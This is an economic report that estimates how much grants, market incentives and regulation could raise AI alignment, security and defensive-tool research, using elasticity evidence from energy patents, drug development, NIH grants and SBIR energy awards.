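# How far funding, prizes and regulation could increase research on AI alignment, security and defensive tools: estimates drawn from energy, medicine and defense

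## What an innovation elasticity measures and what an estimate for AI safety research needs

An innovation elasticity measures how strongly research responds to an incentive. It is the percentage change in research output that goes with a 1% change in an incentive such as funding or price. Economists have estimated elasticities for research on energy, medicine and automation, mostly by observing what companies and scientists did after prices, markets or policies changed.

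Safety research on artificial intelligence (AI) consists of alignment research and security research. Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Security research protects AI systems, and the software and networks around them, from attack, theft and misuse. Defensive tools are technologies, often built with AI, that help defenders more than attackers, such as programs that repair software flaws automatically.

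A government or foundation that wants more research on AI alignment, security and defensive tools needs to know how much more it would get, and how soon, if it doubled the money or changed the rules that AI companies must follow. The usual economic case for intervening is that companies cannot keep the full benefit of their discoveries, because others copy or learn from them. *A Toolkit of Policies to Promote Innovation* (Bloom, Van Reenen and Williams, 2019) cites an estimate from three decades of US company data that puts the return on research at about 60% for society and about 15% for the company that pays for it.

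*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) presents an economic model in which companies that build products on a large language model bear safety-related costs. They will therefore pay more for access to a safer language model, which gives its provider a reason to invest in safety. Audits and fines raise that investment without public funds, but they cut the profits from using AI and might slow its adoption. Subsidies raise both investment and profits, but the regulator has to fund them. The economic model contains no measured elasticity, but it suggests that researchers could include a rule in the same calculation as a grant by expressing the rule as a change in the earnings from safety work or the cost of neglecting it.

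### The formula and an invented example

If the elasticity stays constant, the new level of research follows from the old one:

new research = old research × (new incentive ÷ old incentive)^elasticity

Suppose a field has 100 researchers, the elasticity of researchers to funding is 0.5, and the budget grows by 20%. The incentive ratio is 1.2, and 1.2 to the power 0.5 is about 1.095, so the field grows to about 109.5 researchers, an increase of 9.5%. Doubling the budget would give about 141 researchers. With an elasticity of 1, doubling the budget would double the field, and with an elasticity of 0 it would add no researchers. For small changes, multiplying the percentages gives a close approximation (0.5 × 20% = 10%), but the error grows with the size of the change. For a doubling, this method gives an increase of 50%, while the formula gives 41%.

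An elasticity below 1 also means that each additional researcher costs more than the average one. If the field began with $20 million, or $200,000 per researcher, the extra $4 million adds 9.5 researchers at about $420,000 each. Some of the difference might go to higher pay for existing researchers, and some to equipment or to recruits who are harder to attract.

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, applies a formula of this kind to AI in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). Gan models a laboratory that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and capability research, which makes AI systems more powerful or more efficient. The pace of capability research has an elasticity of one half with respect to its computing power, so halving that computing power cuts the pace to about 71% of its former value. Gan chose this elasticity for illustration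 and did not estimate it from data, so it is not evidence about real laboratories.

### Which response the number describes

Two economists can report very different elasticities for the same policy and both be right, because they may define "research" and "response" differently.

The most obvious reason estimates differ is the length of time they cover. A funder can change a budget in a month, but training a researcher takes years. Bloom and colleagues conclude from many studies of tax relief that a 10% fall in the after-tax cost of research raises research spending by at least 10% in the long run, an elasticity of 1 or more in absolute size. The first-year figure could be much lower. Acemoglu's *Distorted Innovation* (2023) reports a coefficient of 0.87 for automation patents over five years and a long-run effect of 1.14. Using 1.14 to forecast next year's response would overstate it.

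The level of research also differs from its share of the total. In Gan's scenario the laboratory's stock of computing power doubles every six months, so a safety team with a constant 5% share has twice as much computing power after half a year. Many studies of innovation measure the ratio of one kind of patent to another, which is closer to a share than a level. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 AI researchers work on safety and a policy raises the ratio of safety researchers to all others by 20%. If the total stays at 1,000, safety gains about 18 people, all from other AI research. If the total grows, the same 20% could mean a larger gain with nobody leaving other AI research. In Acemoglu's reading of the energy literature, prices may change the direction of research more than its total, so a large elasticity of the ratio does not prove a large increase in research overall.

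Studies also differ in whether they count inputs (people, money, computing power) or outputs (papers, patents, working tools). Inputs are easier to count but also easier to inflate. Bloom and colleagues cite evidence that companies in China relabeled existing spending as research after a change in corporate tax rules. They are somewhat reassured by studies in which patents, productivity or jobs also rose after tax changes, though with a delay. An estimate of how funding affects output needs an elasticity for each step. If researchers respond to funding with an elasticity of 0.5, and output responds to researchers with the same elasticity, doubling the funding raises output by only about 19% (2 to the power 0.25).

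Gan's scenario also assumes that half of the laboratory's safety learning continues without dedicated computing power, for example through study of models already in use, and that the other half grows with the square root of safety's share of computing power. Under these assumptions, doubling that share from 5% to 10% speeds up safety learning by about a fifth.

A one-time increase in the amount of research differs from a lasting increase in its growth rate, and confusing the two can produce large errors. If the field of 100 researchers in the earlier example grew by 10% a year without any intervention, it would have 161 people after five years. A budget that stays 20% above its old path raises this by 9.5%, to about 176. Someone who read the 9.5% as extra growth every year would forecast about 244. If the one-time gain arrives gradually over the five years, annual growth rises from 10% to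 about 12% and then falls back to 10%. Keeping growth permanently higher requires an incentive that keeps growing, and the elasticity determines how much faster research grows as a result. In Gan's model, with an elasticity of one half, research capacity doubles every twelve months when computing power doubles every six.

### How incentives steer research

Directed technical change is the theory that incentives shape which technologies researchers develop, as well as how much research they do. The British economist John Hicks gave an early version of it in *The Theory of Wages* (1932). To explain why far more inventions saved labor than capital, he argued that a change in the relative prices of labor and capital is "a spur to invention, and to invention of a particular kind", the kind that uses less of whatever has become expensive. In Europe capital had grown faster than the workforce for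 centuries, so inventors had reason to save labor. Hicks called inventions that result from such price changes "induced" and all others "autonomous". An elasticity describes only the induced part, and whatever researchers would have invented anyway belongs to the baseline.

Economists took up the subject again in the 1960s, but Acemoglu notes that their results depended on ad hoc rules for how technology chooses its direction. From 1998 on, he and others built models in which inventors pick the technology they expect to be most profitable. In *Directed Technical Change* (2002) he separated two forces behind this choice. Scarcity raises a resource's price, which encourages inventions that work with it, while abundance enlarges the market for such inventions. The market effect outweighs the price effect when producers can easily swap one resource for the other. Economists call this ease of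 swapping the elasticity of substitution, which is a different quantity from the innovation elasticity.

Acemoglu's 2023 model has two competing technologies, such as clean and dirty energy, and a fixed number of scientists, who work wherever they expect to earn more. As scientists improve one technology, its products become more plentiful and cheaper, so income in that area falls, and scientists stop moving once both areas pay the same. Acemoglu says it would be straightforward to let the number of scientists depend on pay, and this choice matters a good deal for AI. If the number is fixed, each new safety researcher is one fewer person on something else, perhaps capability research. If higher pay also draws people from physics or mathematics, or keeps graduates in research, safety research can grow without shrinking other AI research.

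The same model includes path dependence, meaning that past advances in a field make further advances there easier. Researchers accumulate methods, data, software and colleagues suited to the problems they have worked on. Someone who has spent ten years making models more efficient can probably produce another efficiency result sooner than a first result in alignment, so equal pay will not move her to alignment. *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre, Hémous and colleagues, 2016) found this pattern in car patents from 80 countries. Companies tended to keep innovating in the kind of technology, clean or dirty, that they had worked on before, and knowledge spreading from other companies had a similar effect.

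Path dependence keeps researchers in their old field at first, but it also multiplies the effect of a lasting push, because each advance in the new field makes the next one easier. In Acemoglu's equations, the long-run effect equals the response within one period divided by (1 − δ), where δ, between 0 and 1, measures the strength of path dependence. He estimated δ at 0.23 for automation, which raises the response from 0.87 within one period to 1.14 in the long run. If path dependence is strong enough to outweigh the falling prices that normally pull scientists back, the model has no lasting balance and all research ends up in one technology. His estimates for automation, health and energy all fall short of that point.

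Hemous and Olsen (2021) survey this literature in *Directed Technical Change in Labor and Environmental Economics* and call it increasingly evident that the direction of technology responds to economic incentives. Theorists have begun to apply the idea to AI, but for goals other than alignment and security. For example, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026), in *Steering Technological Progress*, ask how to guide innovation so that it raises demand for workers.

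### What an estimate for AI needs

Forecasting safety research from an elasticity also requires a baseline, the size of the intervention, an allowance for additionality, and a time path.

The baseline is the number of researchers, or the amount of money or computing power, the field would have had without the intervention. If safety research is already growing quickly, a before-and-after comparison overstates a new program's effect because it includes growth that would have happened anyway.

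An elasticity treats an intervention as a proportional change, so the starting amount matters as much as the new money. An extra $50 million doubles the funding of a field that had $50 million but adds only 5% to a field that had $1 billion. Anyone estimating the effect on safety research must therefore decide whether to count what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. Leaving it out could make a modest grant program look like an enormous change in incentives.

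The elasticity must match the incentive being studied. Acemoglu's long-run estimates differ widely by field, including 0.11 for medical research, measured against the burden of disease, 1.14 for automation, measured against the aging of the workforce, and 1.89 in absolute value for car patents, measured against fuel prices. By the formula, doubling the incentive would raise medical research by about 8% and the ratio of automation patents to other patents by about 120%. None of these estimates measures the response to grants or fines, and using any of them for AI would mean applying a result from one field to another, which economists call transfer.

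Additionality is the share of the research a program pays for that nobody would have done without it. It falls below 100% when public money replaces private spending or bids researchers away from other useful work (crowding out), or when companies relabel what they already do. Local estimates can also overstate it. Bloom and colleagues warn that a tax credit in one state may only attract research from another, and a grant that moves an alignment team between cities adds little to the world's alignment research. An elasticity estimated from the total research in a field already reflects some of these losses, so discounting it again would count them twice. The full discount is needed when the starting figure is a count of funded projects or new hires, because some of them would have gone ahead anyway.

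The time path shows when the response arrives. An elasticity of 1 may be of little help to a government worried about the next three years if the full response takes ten.

### Three views of the response

Economists' evidence supports three views of how research would react, and they lead to different forecasts for AI.

One view, based mainly on evidence from energy and medicine, is that research follows prices and markets. If this is also true of AI, safety research would grow substantially if customers paid more for safe systems, governments promised to buy defensive tools, or rules made unsafe systems expensive to sell. Grants would matter less than expected revenue, and much of the growth would happen inside companies.

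According to a second view, public money draws in more research than it pays for directly. Its supporters point to health grants, energy awards and defense contracts, where publicly funded discoveries may give companies something to build on. If they are right, a larger public budget for alignment and security would attract private spending, so total spending could rise by more than the grants.

The third view is that capable researchers are too scarce and specialized to redirect cheaply. Extra money would at first go largely to higher salaries, and the field would grow only as fast as people could train or change direction. Bloom and colleagues give this view some support. They judge that tax credits and public funding work best in the short run, but that increasing the supply of skilled people, through immigration or more university places in science and engineering, is likely to do more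 in the long run. On this view, doubling the budget would quickly raise spending at safety organizations but would take much longer to improve their results.

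## The view that research follows prices and markets, from energy and medicine

Economists who hold this view think companies pay for research because they expect to sell what comes out of it. A carmaker develops a more efficient engine because it expects to sell cars with it, and it expects to sell more of them when fuel is expensive. If research works this way in general, a government can redirect it without choosing projects or hiring scientists. It can change what people pay, or how many of them can pay, and leave companies to adjust their research. Acemoglu assumes that competing companies and scientists are better placed than officials to try out new methods. He wants governments to correct distortions that economists can measure, such as pollution that nobody pays for, instead of choosing which companies or technologies should succeed.

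The most persuasive evidence comes from changes in prices or markets that had little to do with the state of the science. The energy crises of the 1970s made fuel expensive, the baby boom generation aged, and US health officials changed their vaccine policies. Economists could then check whether inventors responded.

### Energy prices and patents

In a draft of *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, the economist David Popp (1999) examined whether American inventors turned to energy technology when energy became expensive. He sorted US patents from 1970 to 1994 into 22 groups of technology. Half of the groups supply energy, as solar power does, and half save it, for example by reusing waste heat from factories. He kept only patents granted to Americans, because his data did not cover the conditions foreign inventors faced, and left out patents held by government agencies. He dated each patent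 by its application and stopped at 1990, since many later applications were still awaiting a decision.

Popp measured each group's share of all successful patent applications by Americans outside government. Raw counts could have been misleading, because total domestic applications fell from 54,894 in 1971 to 31,548 in 1985 and recovered to 59,032 by 1990, and some of that swing may reflect changes in how willing inventors were to patent. He related the logarithm of the share to the logarithm of the energy price in the same year and the year before, so the price coefficients are elasticities. He also controlled for federal spending on energy research and for how much useful knowledge inventors in each group could build on, which he estimated from citations, reasoning that a patent has proved useful if later patents cite it often.

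Popp (2002), in the published version of *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, reported that higher energy prices and better existing knowledge both had strongly significant positive effects on patenting. In most of the technology groups, patenting peaked in the late 1970s, although energy prices kept rising until 1981. Popp took this as a sign of diminishing returns, meaning that inventors had already found many of the easier ideas. An estimate that leaves out the state of existing knowledge would therefore understate the effect of prices, because patents fell while prices were still rising. In a long research program, a constant incentive may likewise produce less new work each year as the field uses up its best opportunities.

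Ley, Stucki and Woerter studied industries in 18 member countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, over 30 years. When average energy prices over the previous five years were 10% higher, industries produced 3.4% more green innovations, and the ratio of green to other innovations rose by 4.8%. The corresponding elasticities are about 0.35 and 0.49. Together, these figures imply that other innovations fell by a little over 1%, so the ratio rose mostly because green innovation increased and partly because other innovation declined.

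Studies disagree on how quickly innovation responds to energy prices. In Popp's data, the share of energy patents moved most closely with the price in the same year, and the link with earlier prices weakened quickly. Ley and colleagues found a larger effect the longer the lag between prices and innovation. The two results may be compatible if inventors file the patents they can produce quickly as soon as prices rise, while larger projects take years. A forecast for a new field should probably allow for both quick and delayed responses.

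Acemoglu argues that prices change the direction of research more than its total amount, partly on the basis of a study by Newell, Jaffe and Stavins of air conditioners and gas water heaters in Sears catalogs from 1957 to 1993. They found that higher energy prices made the models on offer more efficient but had no significant effect on the overall pace of improvement, and that the more efficient models tended to cost more. Later work on the US shale gas boom showed that green patenting surged while natural gas was expensive and declined once the boom took hold. A government that raises the reward for safety research for three years and then withdraws it should likewise expect some of the researchers to leave.

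The 2016 study of car patents by Aghion and his co-authors, which found path dependence, is also one of the cleaner tests of how prices affect research. Comparing countries is risky because a country with high fuel taxes may differ from others in many ways. Aghion and his co-authors therefore calculated a fuel price for each company by averaging tax-inclusive prices across the countries where it sold cars, weighted by each country's fixed share of the company's sales. Two carmakers based in the same city could then face different prices because one sold mostly in high-tax countries. Companies that faced higher fuel prices patented more hybrid and electric technology and less combustion-engine technology.

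### Market size and new medicines

Drug companies can see some changes in their markets decades ahead. As the baby boomers aged, demand moved from drugs used by younger and middle-aged people toward treatments for the diseases of old age. In 2004 Acemoglu and Joshua Linn used these shifts to estimate how drug development responds to market size. In their baseline estimate, as Acemoglu reports it, a 1% larger market is associated with 4% more new nongeneric drugs.

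An elasticity of 4 is so large that it calls for caution. A market 10% bigger would bring 46% more new drugs, and a market twice as big would bring sixteen times as many. As a rough benchmark, the elasticity would be 1 if every drug cost the same to develop and companies kept entering until sales just covered that cost. With an elasticity of 4, a market 10% larger would leave each new drug with about 25% less revenue. Companies might accept that if development had become cheaper, or if they expected spending per patient to rise along with the number of patients. In the second case, higher spending would explain part of the increase in new drugs, and age structure alone would have had a smaller effect. The estimate probably holds only for modest changes around the conditions in which Acemoglu and Linn observed it.

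Amy Finkelstein, also writing in 2004, studied three US policies that made vaccines more profitable. In 1986 Congress protected the makers of several childhood vaccines from lawsuits over adverse reactions. In 1991 federal health officials recommended that all infants receive the hepatitis B vaccine. In 1993 Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, began covering the full cost of flu vaccination. Clinical trials for the affected vaccines became 2.5 times as likely.

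Converting this result into an elasticity requires knowing how much each policy enlarged the market. If the market doubled, a 2.5-fold rise implies an elasticity of about 1.3. If it grew tenfold, the elasticity is only about 0.4. Finkelstein's 2.5 is a fold increase, so it can't be compared directly with Acemoglu and Linn's 4, which is an elasticity.

Finkelstein also found no increase in patents. Acemoglu suggests that companies may already have known how to design these vaccines, so the policies led them to test and sell them. Defensive AI tools may likewise be closer to a finished product than alignment methods are. A larger market could quickly lead more companies to turn known methods for finding software flaws into products, but do little for alignment problems that nobody yet knows how to solve.

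Medical research at an earlier stage responds much less. The 2023 lecture includes an estimate for scientific articles about 279 diseases in 193 countries between 1990 and 2019. When a disease caused 1% more lost years of healthy life in a country, researchers there wrote only 0.11% to 0.14% more articles about it. The gap between 0.11 and 4 is partly due to distance from the market, since many articles come from universities and hospitals that earn nothing from drug sales. It is also partly due to the difference in incentive, because the burden of a disease measures need, and people who need a treatment cannot always pay for it.

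The time a product takes to reach the market also affects research. Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams showed in 2015 that US patent law favors treatments for late-stage cancer over early treatment and prevention. Patents last for a fixed term, and a trial of a preventive drug has to run until enough people would have fallen ill, which uses up years of patent protection before the first sale. Companies therefore have less reason to work on prevention, even when patients would value it. A company that expects to earn from an alignment method only after several generations of AI models faces a similar disadvantage.

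### Research that few people pay for

These cases all involve a product that somebody buys, but alignment research has few direct buyers. A bank may pay for software that blocks intruders, but hardly anyone commissions a study of why a language model misleads its users. Much of the harm from a badly aligned system could fall on people who never bought it.

Acemoglu, Jacob Moscona, Karthik Sastry and Heidi Williams found that global medical research responds to the burden of disease in rich countries but not in poor ones. The need in poor countries is at least as great, but it has not attracted research without money behind it. If the benefits of alignment go mainly to people who are not AI companies' customers, the market could neglect alignment research in the same way, even if companies are responsive to their customers.

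Economists who think research follows prices can reasonably argue that it does so even when nobody buys the research itself. Drivers do not buy patents on hybrid engines, but the price of fuel made economical cars more valuable to them, which gave carmakers a reason to develop such cars. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* models a similar effect, in which companies that bear the cost of failures pay more for a safer language model. Where there is no buyer, a government can become one, as Medicare did for flu vaccines, or promise to buy a product that does not yet exist.

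This view fits some kinds of safety research better than others. Security research and defensive tools resemble vaccines, since organizations already pay for protection and a change in rules or insurance could make them pay more. Research that makes a chatbot follow instructions more reliably also has a market, because customers notice when it fails. Studies of failures that might appear only in future, more capable systems have almost no paying customers today. Elasticities are of little use there because they relate percentage changes, and a 20% increase in an incentive near zero still leaves it near zero.

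A purchase promise or a liability rule would then have to create the incentive from nothing. COVID-19 may be the closest precedent. Demand for a vaccine against the new virus went from zero to enormous, and Acemoglu notes that new vaccines and a new body of scientific knowledge followed. This gives some support to the view that markets can draw out new science as well as new products. However, it can't be used to estimate an elasticity, because a percentage increase from zero is undefined. The comparison is also limited because few governments will treat alignment as urgently as a pandemic.

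Acemoglu points out that, apart from any financial reward, a scientific community may value some breakthroughs because they excite colleagues or build a reputation. He gives AI as a possible example, since many AI researchers most admire systems that match human performance. In his equations, this would appear as a community overestimating how productive one line of research is. A price signal could still shift such a community, but only if it outweighed the prestige.

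### One equation for automation, medicine and cars

To compare fields, Acemoglu took the data from three earlier studies and fitted essentially the same equation to each. In the version for two competing technologies, and leaving out the terms that allow for differences between countries, companies and periods, it reads:

ln(new ratio ÷ stock ratio) = −ρ × ln(stock ratio) + χ × ln(incentive) + λ × change in ln(incentive)

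The new ratio is the number of new patents in one technology divided by the number in the other over five or ten years. The stock ratio compares accumulated patents in the same way, with each patent's weight falling by 20% a year. The coefficient χ measures the response to the level of the incentive, and λ measures the additional response to a recent or expected change in it.

The path-dependence parameter δ, equal to 1 − ρ, measures how strongly past patents of one kind lead to more of the same kind. For automation, ρ is 0.77 and δ is 0.23. Suppose two countries have the same incentives, but the first has accumulated twice as many automation patents relative to other patents. The equation implies that the first country's ratio of new automation patents to other new patents will be about 17% higher than the second's (2^0.23 ≈ 1.17). The two ratios would be equal if δ were 0, and the first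 would be twice the second if δ were 1. Past work therefore gives automation a moderate advantage. It gives medical research almost none, since δ there is 0.07 over five-year periods and 0 over ten-year periods.

The long-run effect follows from the same equation. Once the incentive has been stable for long enough, the mix of new patents matches the mix in the stock, so the left side is zero and the change term drops out. The stock ratio then rises with the incentive by χ ÷ ρ, which is how 0.87 becomes 1.14 for automation. The ratio among new patents reaches 77% of its long-run response in the first period (81% for cars), while the ratio in the accumulated stock responds more slowly.

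The table sets these long-run effects beside the earlier estimates. Its last column applies the elasticity formula to a 10% rise in the incentive.

| Incentive | What the researchers counted | Elasticity | Effect of a 10% rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy prices over five years (Ley and colleagues) | Green innovations | About 0.35 | 3.4% more |
| Size of the market (Acemoglu and Linn) | New nongeneric drugs | 4 | 46% more |
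| Burden of a disease (Acemoglu) | Scientific articles on it | 0.11 to 0.14 | About 1% more |
| Aging of the workforce (Acemoglu) | Automation patents relative to others | 1.14 to 1.52 | Ratio 11% to 16% higher |
| Gasoline prices (Acemoglu) | Dirty car patents relative to clean | −1.89 to −1.23 | Ratio 16% to 11% lower |

According to the notes to his main results, Acemoglu divided the number of dirty patents, for combustion engines, by the number of clean ones. The negative effect for cars therefore means that expensive gasoline moves carmakers away from dirty technology, as Aghion and his co-authors had found with the same data. A remark in the lecture's text and a formula in its appendix invert the ratio, which would mean that higher gasoline prices reduce clean patenting. Both are probably slips, because that reading contradicts the original study and the logic of the model.

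The figures for automation and cars describe one technology relative to another, so forecasting patent numbers also requires an assumption about the total. By 2005 companies had accumulated about 2.2 dirty car patents for every clean one. Suppose there are 220 dirty and 100 clean patents, gasoline prices rise by 10%, and the total stays at 320. With an elasticity of −1.89, the ratio falls to about 1.84, or roughly 207 dirty and 113 clean patents. Clean patents rise by 13% and dirty ones fall by 6%.

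In a small field, by contrast, a change in the ratio is nearly the same as a change in the level. The ratio of automation patents to all others was about 0.15 in 2005. With an elasticity of 1.14, a 10% rise in the aging measure would raise automation's share of all patents from 13.0% to 14.3%, an increase of about a tenth. The same would hold for safety research as long as it remains a small part of AI research.

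These estimates are uncertain. The automation estimate of 0.87 has a standard error of 0.31, so the data are also consistent with a response 50% smaller or 50% larger. In the lecture's appendix, other reasonable choices of data and method give long-run effects from 1.09 to 3.43 for automation, from 0.11 to 0.34 for medical research and from −0.12 to −2.43 for cars. The weakest car result comes from a version that no longer compares each company with its own past, so it could easily mistake lasting differences between companies for effects of fuel prices. The ten-year car estimate of −1.06 has a standard error of 0.66, so the true effect could be zero.

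The evidence is more consistent on the direction of the response than on its size. Automation responds to policy as well as to aging. Antoine Dechezleprêtre and his co-authors found that German reforms that weakened worker protections, and so presumably made labor cheaper, were associated with fewer automation patents. The US estimates for medical research, 0.26 and 0.34, are two to three times the worldwide figures, which fits the finding that research responds to disease where patients or insurers can pay.

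Supporters of this view also take the estimates to show how far an uncorrected market can depart from what society would choose. Acemoglu calculated that, counting only the damage that carbon emissions do to the United States, the best ratio of dirty to clean car patents would be about 44% of the actual ratio in his five-year estimate. He calls such results suggestive and urges ample caution because the cost of pollution is uncertain. A similar calculation for AI would need an agreed figure for the harm that unsafe systems do to people who neither buy nor sell them.

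### Spillovers between fields and the speed of a transition

Many models of directed technical change assume that researchers learn only from earlier work on the same technology. An established technology's large lead then keeps growing, because its bigger market attracts more research. Small incentives achieve almost nothing, and only a "big push" of very large subsidies can overcome the lead, after which research switches completely to the rival technology. If alignment research trailed capability research in this way, modest grants and rules would have almost no effect.

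Donald (2025), in *Spillovers and the Direction of Innovation*, argues that new technologies usually build on earlier ones. Tesla's engineers built their first prototype by replacing an ordinary car's engine with batteries. The inventors of the modern solar cell at Bell Labs used knowledge of silicon from earlier semiconductor research. Economists call such borrowed knowledge a spillover, and it lets a field that is behind catch up. Market size has the opposite effect, favoring the field that is ahead. Donald combines both effects into one measure of how strongly the economy favors technologies that already lead.

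His main result is that larger transitions happen more slowly. Where leaders have a strong advantage, a favored newcomer takes a long time to overtake them, but the same advantage then carries it far ahead. Where the advantage is weak, research shifts quickly but by less. Acemoglu's formula has a milder version of this trade-off. With a δ of 0.23, new research makes about three quarters of its eventual move in the first period. With a δ of 0.8, the eventual move would be five times as large as the first response and take much longer.

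Donald measured spillovers from the citations between US patents and applied his model to transport and electricity, with a carbon price of $51 and a subsidy for clean innovation equivalent to a 30% tax credit. In the long run, the quality of clean technology relative to dirty technology rose by 92.3% in transport and 98.5% in electricity. Half of this adjustment took 83 years in transport and 97 years in electricity. If the gap closes at a steady proportional rate, clean technology would gain only about 5% on dirty technology in the first ten years.

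These half-lives are compatible with carmakers changing their patenting within five years, because the two results measure different things. The car estimate concerns the mix of new patents, which companies can change as soon as they assign engineers to other projects. Donald's figure concerns the accumulated quality of a technology, which changes slowly because each year's research adds little to what is already there. A policy could therefore redirect researchers and still leave the technology almost unchanged for a decade. AI would probably change faster than power plants and vehicles, since the field is younger and its knowledge goes out of date faster.

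In support of the model, Donald shows that it reproduces clean technology's growing market share in the 2010s. Without spillovers, the model wrongly predicts that dirty technology gains share in both sectors. The result still comes from a simulation that relies on citations to measure shared knowledge, and inventors can learn from work they never cite.

Spillovers make a large difference to policy. Without them, the best subsidies for clean transport and clean electricity in his model start at 347.5% and 210.4% of the ordinary innovation subsidy, which is the amount that would close the gap between private and social returns that all technologies share. With spillovers and a carbon price that reflects the full damage, the subsidies average 38.4% and 66% over the first century. Research on other technologies then also contributes to clean technology later, so society does not need to move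 all researchers at once.

The parallel with AI is plausible, because alignment researchers use models, software and training methods that capability researchers built. If those spillovers are strong, modest and steady incentives could advance alignment research without a massive program. But Donald's gentle subsidies suit a society that plans over a century. A government that expects dangerous systems within a few years cannot wait for knowledge to spread between fields, and would have reason to pay much more per researcher for faster progress.

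## The view that public money draws in more research, from health grants, energy awards and defense contracts

A funder that cannot wait for prices or markets to shift research can pay researchers directly. Supporters of public funding expect companies to respond by spending more of their own money on research, which economists call crowding in.

The argument goes back to the economists Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow. According to *Venture Capital Response to Government Funded Basic Science*, they proposed around 1960 that governments should pay for basic science and leave the market to turn the results into products. Public research can give companies ideas for new projects, train the people they hire and supply instruments they use. It can also crowd out their own research, for example by helping rivals enter the market, which reduces what each company can earn.

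Governments and companies both favor promising fields, so public and private research would rise together even if grants achieved nothing. The most convincing studies therefore compare applicants who received money with nearly identical applicants whom the funding rules excluded.

### Health grants and private patents

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) paid for 28% of American medical research in 2008, while drug, biotechnology and device companies paid for 59%. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, used a quirk in the NIH's funding rules to study how its funding affects private patenting.

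About 180 committees, each covering a scientific topic such as cell signaling, score the applications and rank them against others the same committee has reviewed. The money, however, belongs to institutes that mostly specialize in diseases, such as the National Cancer Institute. Each institute must fund its applications in order of their committee rank until its budget runs out. Near the cut-off, an application's success therefore depends partly on which other applications its committee reviewed.

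Azoulay and colleagues illustrate this with two areas of cancer research, cell signaling and tumor physiology. Each area has five applications close to the cut-off, with the same average scores, and each application asks for $2 million. If luck decided, each area could expect half of its requests, or $5 million. In the example, cell signaling wins two grants and tumor physiology wins three, so the first gets $1 million less than expected and the second $1 million more. The researchers calculated such windfalls for real grants, using the 25 applications on either side of each institute's cut-off. A windfall in one year did not predict a windfall in the year before or after, as one would expect if luck caused it.

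They then counted private patents that cited research similar to the work the NIH had funded, whether or not the patents drew on NIH research directly. If public money had only replaced private money, this total would not have changed, but it rose by 2.7 patents for every extra $10 million of NIH funding, an elasticity of about 0.44. At that elasticity, doubling the public budget for a research area would raise private patenting there by about 36%. The average area had one related private patent for every $1.6 million of NIH money, but each additional patent cost about $3.7 million.

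The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of about 1.4 patents and a plausible range from zero to a little over five. A simpler comparison, which follows research areas over time without using windfalls, gives 3.2 to 3.6 patents and elasticities of 0.53 to 0.59. Those figures are more precise, but they depend more on the assumption that the NIH did not steer money toward areas that were about to flourish. Drafts of the study also gave different estimates. The National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *NIH Funding Spurs Private Patenting* (2015), gives 3.1 patents, and the abstract of the working paper, *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2015), gives 2.3.

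A windfall only pays for applications that scientists have already written, so the 2.7 figure measures the effect of funding more of them, further down the ranking. A program that scientists know about in advance might also persuade some of them to enter the field, so its effect could be larger. This matters for alignment research, where a funder may want to attract people who have never applied for a safety grant.

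The patent count also doesn't measure private spending. Azoulay and colleagues note that private patenting could rise even if companies cut their research budgets, for example because scientists trained with NIH money took jobs in industry and patented there. The evidence on spending itself is encouraging, though. Myers's lecture slides, *The Economics of Science* (2024), summarize the same study as showing that NIH funding increases companies' overall research investment and that gains in one area do not come at the expense of others.

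Much of the benefit went to diseases that the money was not meant for. An extra $10 million led to about 1.4 more patents for the same disease and 2.2 for other diseases. Azoulay and colleagues estimated these figures separately, so they do not add up to 2.7. The elasticity for the same disease was about 0.31. The spillover is a bonus for a funder of medicine as a whole, but 0.31 is the more relevant figure for a funder that wants more alignment research in particular. By the formula, it implies a gain of about 24% from doubling the budget.

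The response was also slow. Only 20% of grants from 1980 to 1985 had produced research that a patent drew on within ten years, although the share was rising toward 40% for grants from the early 1990s. After about 15 years, the share was over 60% for grants on allergy and infectious diseases but 20% for mental health. AI researchers publish and apply results much faster than drug companies do, but the gap between diseases suggests that companies could also take up research on defensive tools and alignment at very different speeds.

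### Early and later awards to energy companies

The evidence from energy comes from grants made directly to companies. Through the Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) program, which Congress created in 1982, US agencies set aside part of their research budgets for small firms. In 2013, the Department of Energy's Phase 1 awards paid up to $150,000 for about nine months of work to prove a concept. Winners could then apply for a Phase 2 award of up to $1 million over two years.

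Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, compared companies ranked just above the cut-off for an award with those ranked just below it. Department officials rank the applicants in each competition, about eleven on average, without knowing how many will win. A separate office decides that number. The companies on either side of the cut-off had similar ages, locations and earlier patents, so later differences probably come from the money.

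An early award roughly doubled a company's chance of raising venture capital, which is private investment in young companies. An earlier draft, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014), reported a rise from 10% to 19%. Howell (2019), in *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*, found that winners also produced about 2.5 times as many patents as they otherwise would have, with each patent weighted by its citations. Her summary gives this as a 250% increase, but her method implies about 150%. A different statistical model gave a gain of only about 30%, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

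Part of the money went to higher pay. Winners had about 19% more employees than they would have had without the award, but their payroll was about 29% higher and their average wages about 11% higher. A safety organization would probably also spend part of a grant on raises.

The later awards achieved much less per dollar. The $1 million award roughly doubled a company's citation-weighted patents, while the early award, less than a sixth of the size, increased them by a larger proportion. The later award had no statistically significant effect on employment, revenue or wages. Few companies competed for each later award, so Howell could not compare near-winners with near-losers. If officials picked the better companies, the estimated gain in patents is too high.

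Some of the difference comes from which companies applied. In NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, a review of her own research, Howell reports that almost 40% of early winners never applied for the later award, and that these were disproportionately companies that had raised venture capital. The rules barred companies that had changed their business strategy or sold more than half their shares to investors. The program therefore lost many of its most promising companies at the stage with the largest awards.

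Awards also worked less well for experienced applicants. Each previous award from the department cut the effect of a new one on patents by about 20%. Howell found the largest gains among young companies, and no significant gain in patents among those more than nine years old. Her explanation is that investors find a new energy technology hard to judge and a young company has little collateral, so a small grant can pay for work that would otherwise not happen. An established company can pay for the same work itself.

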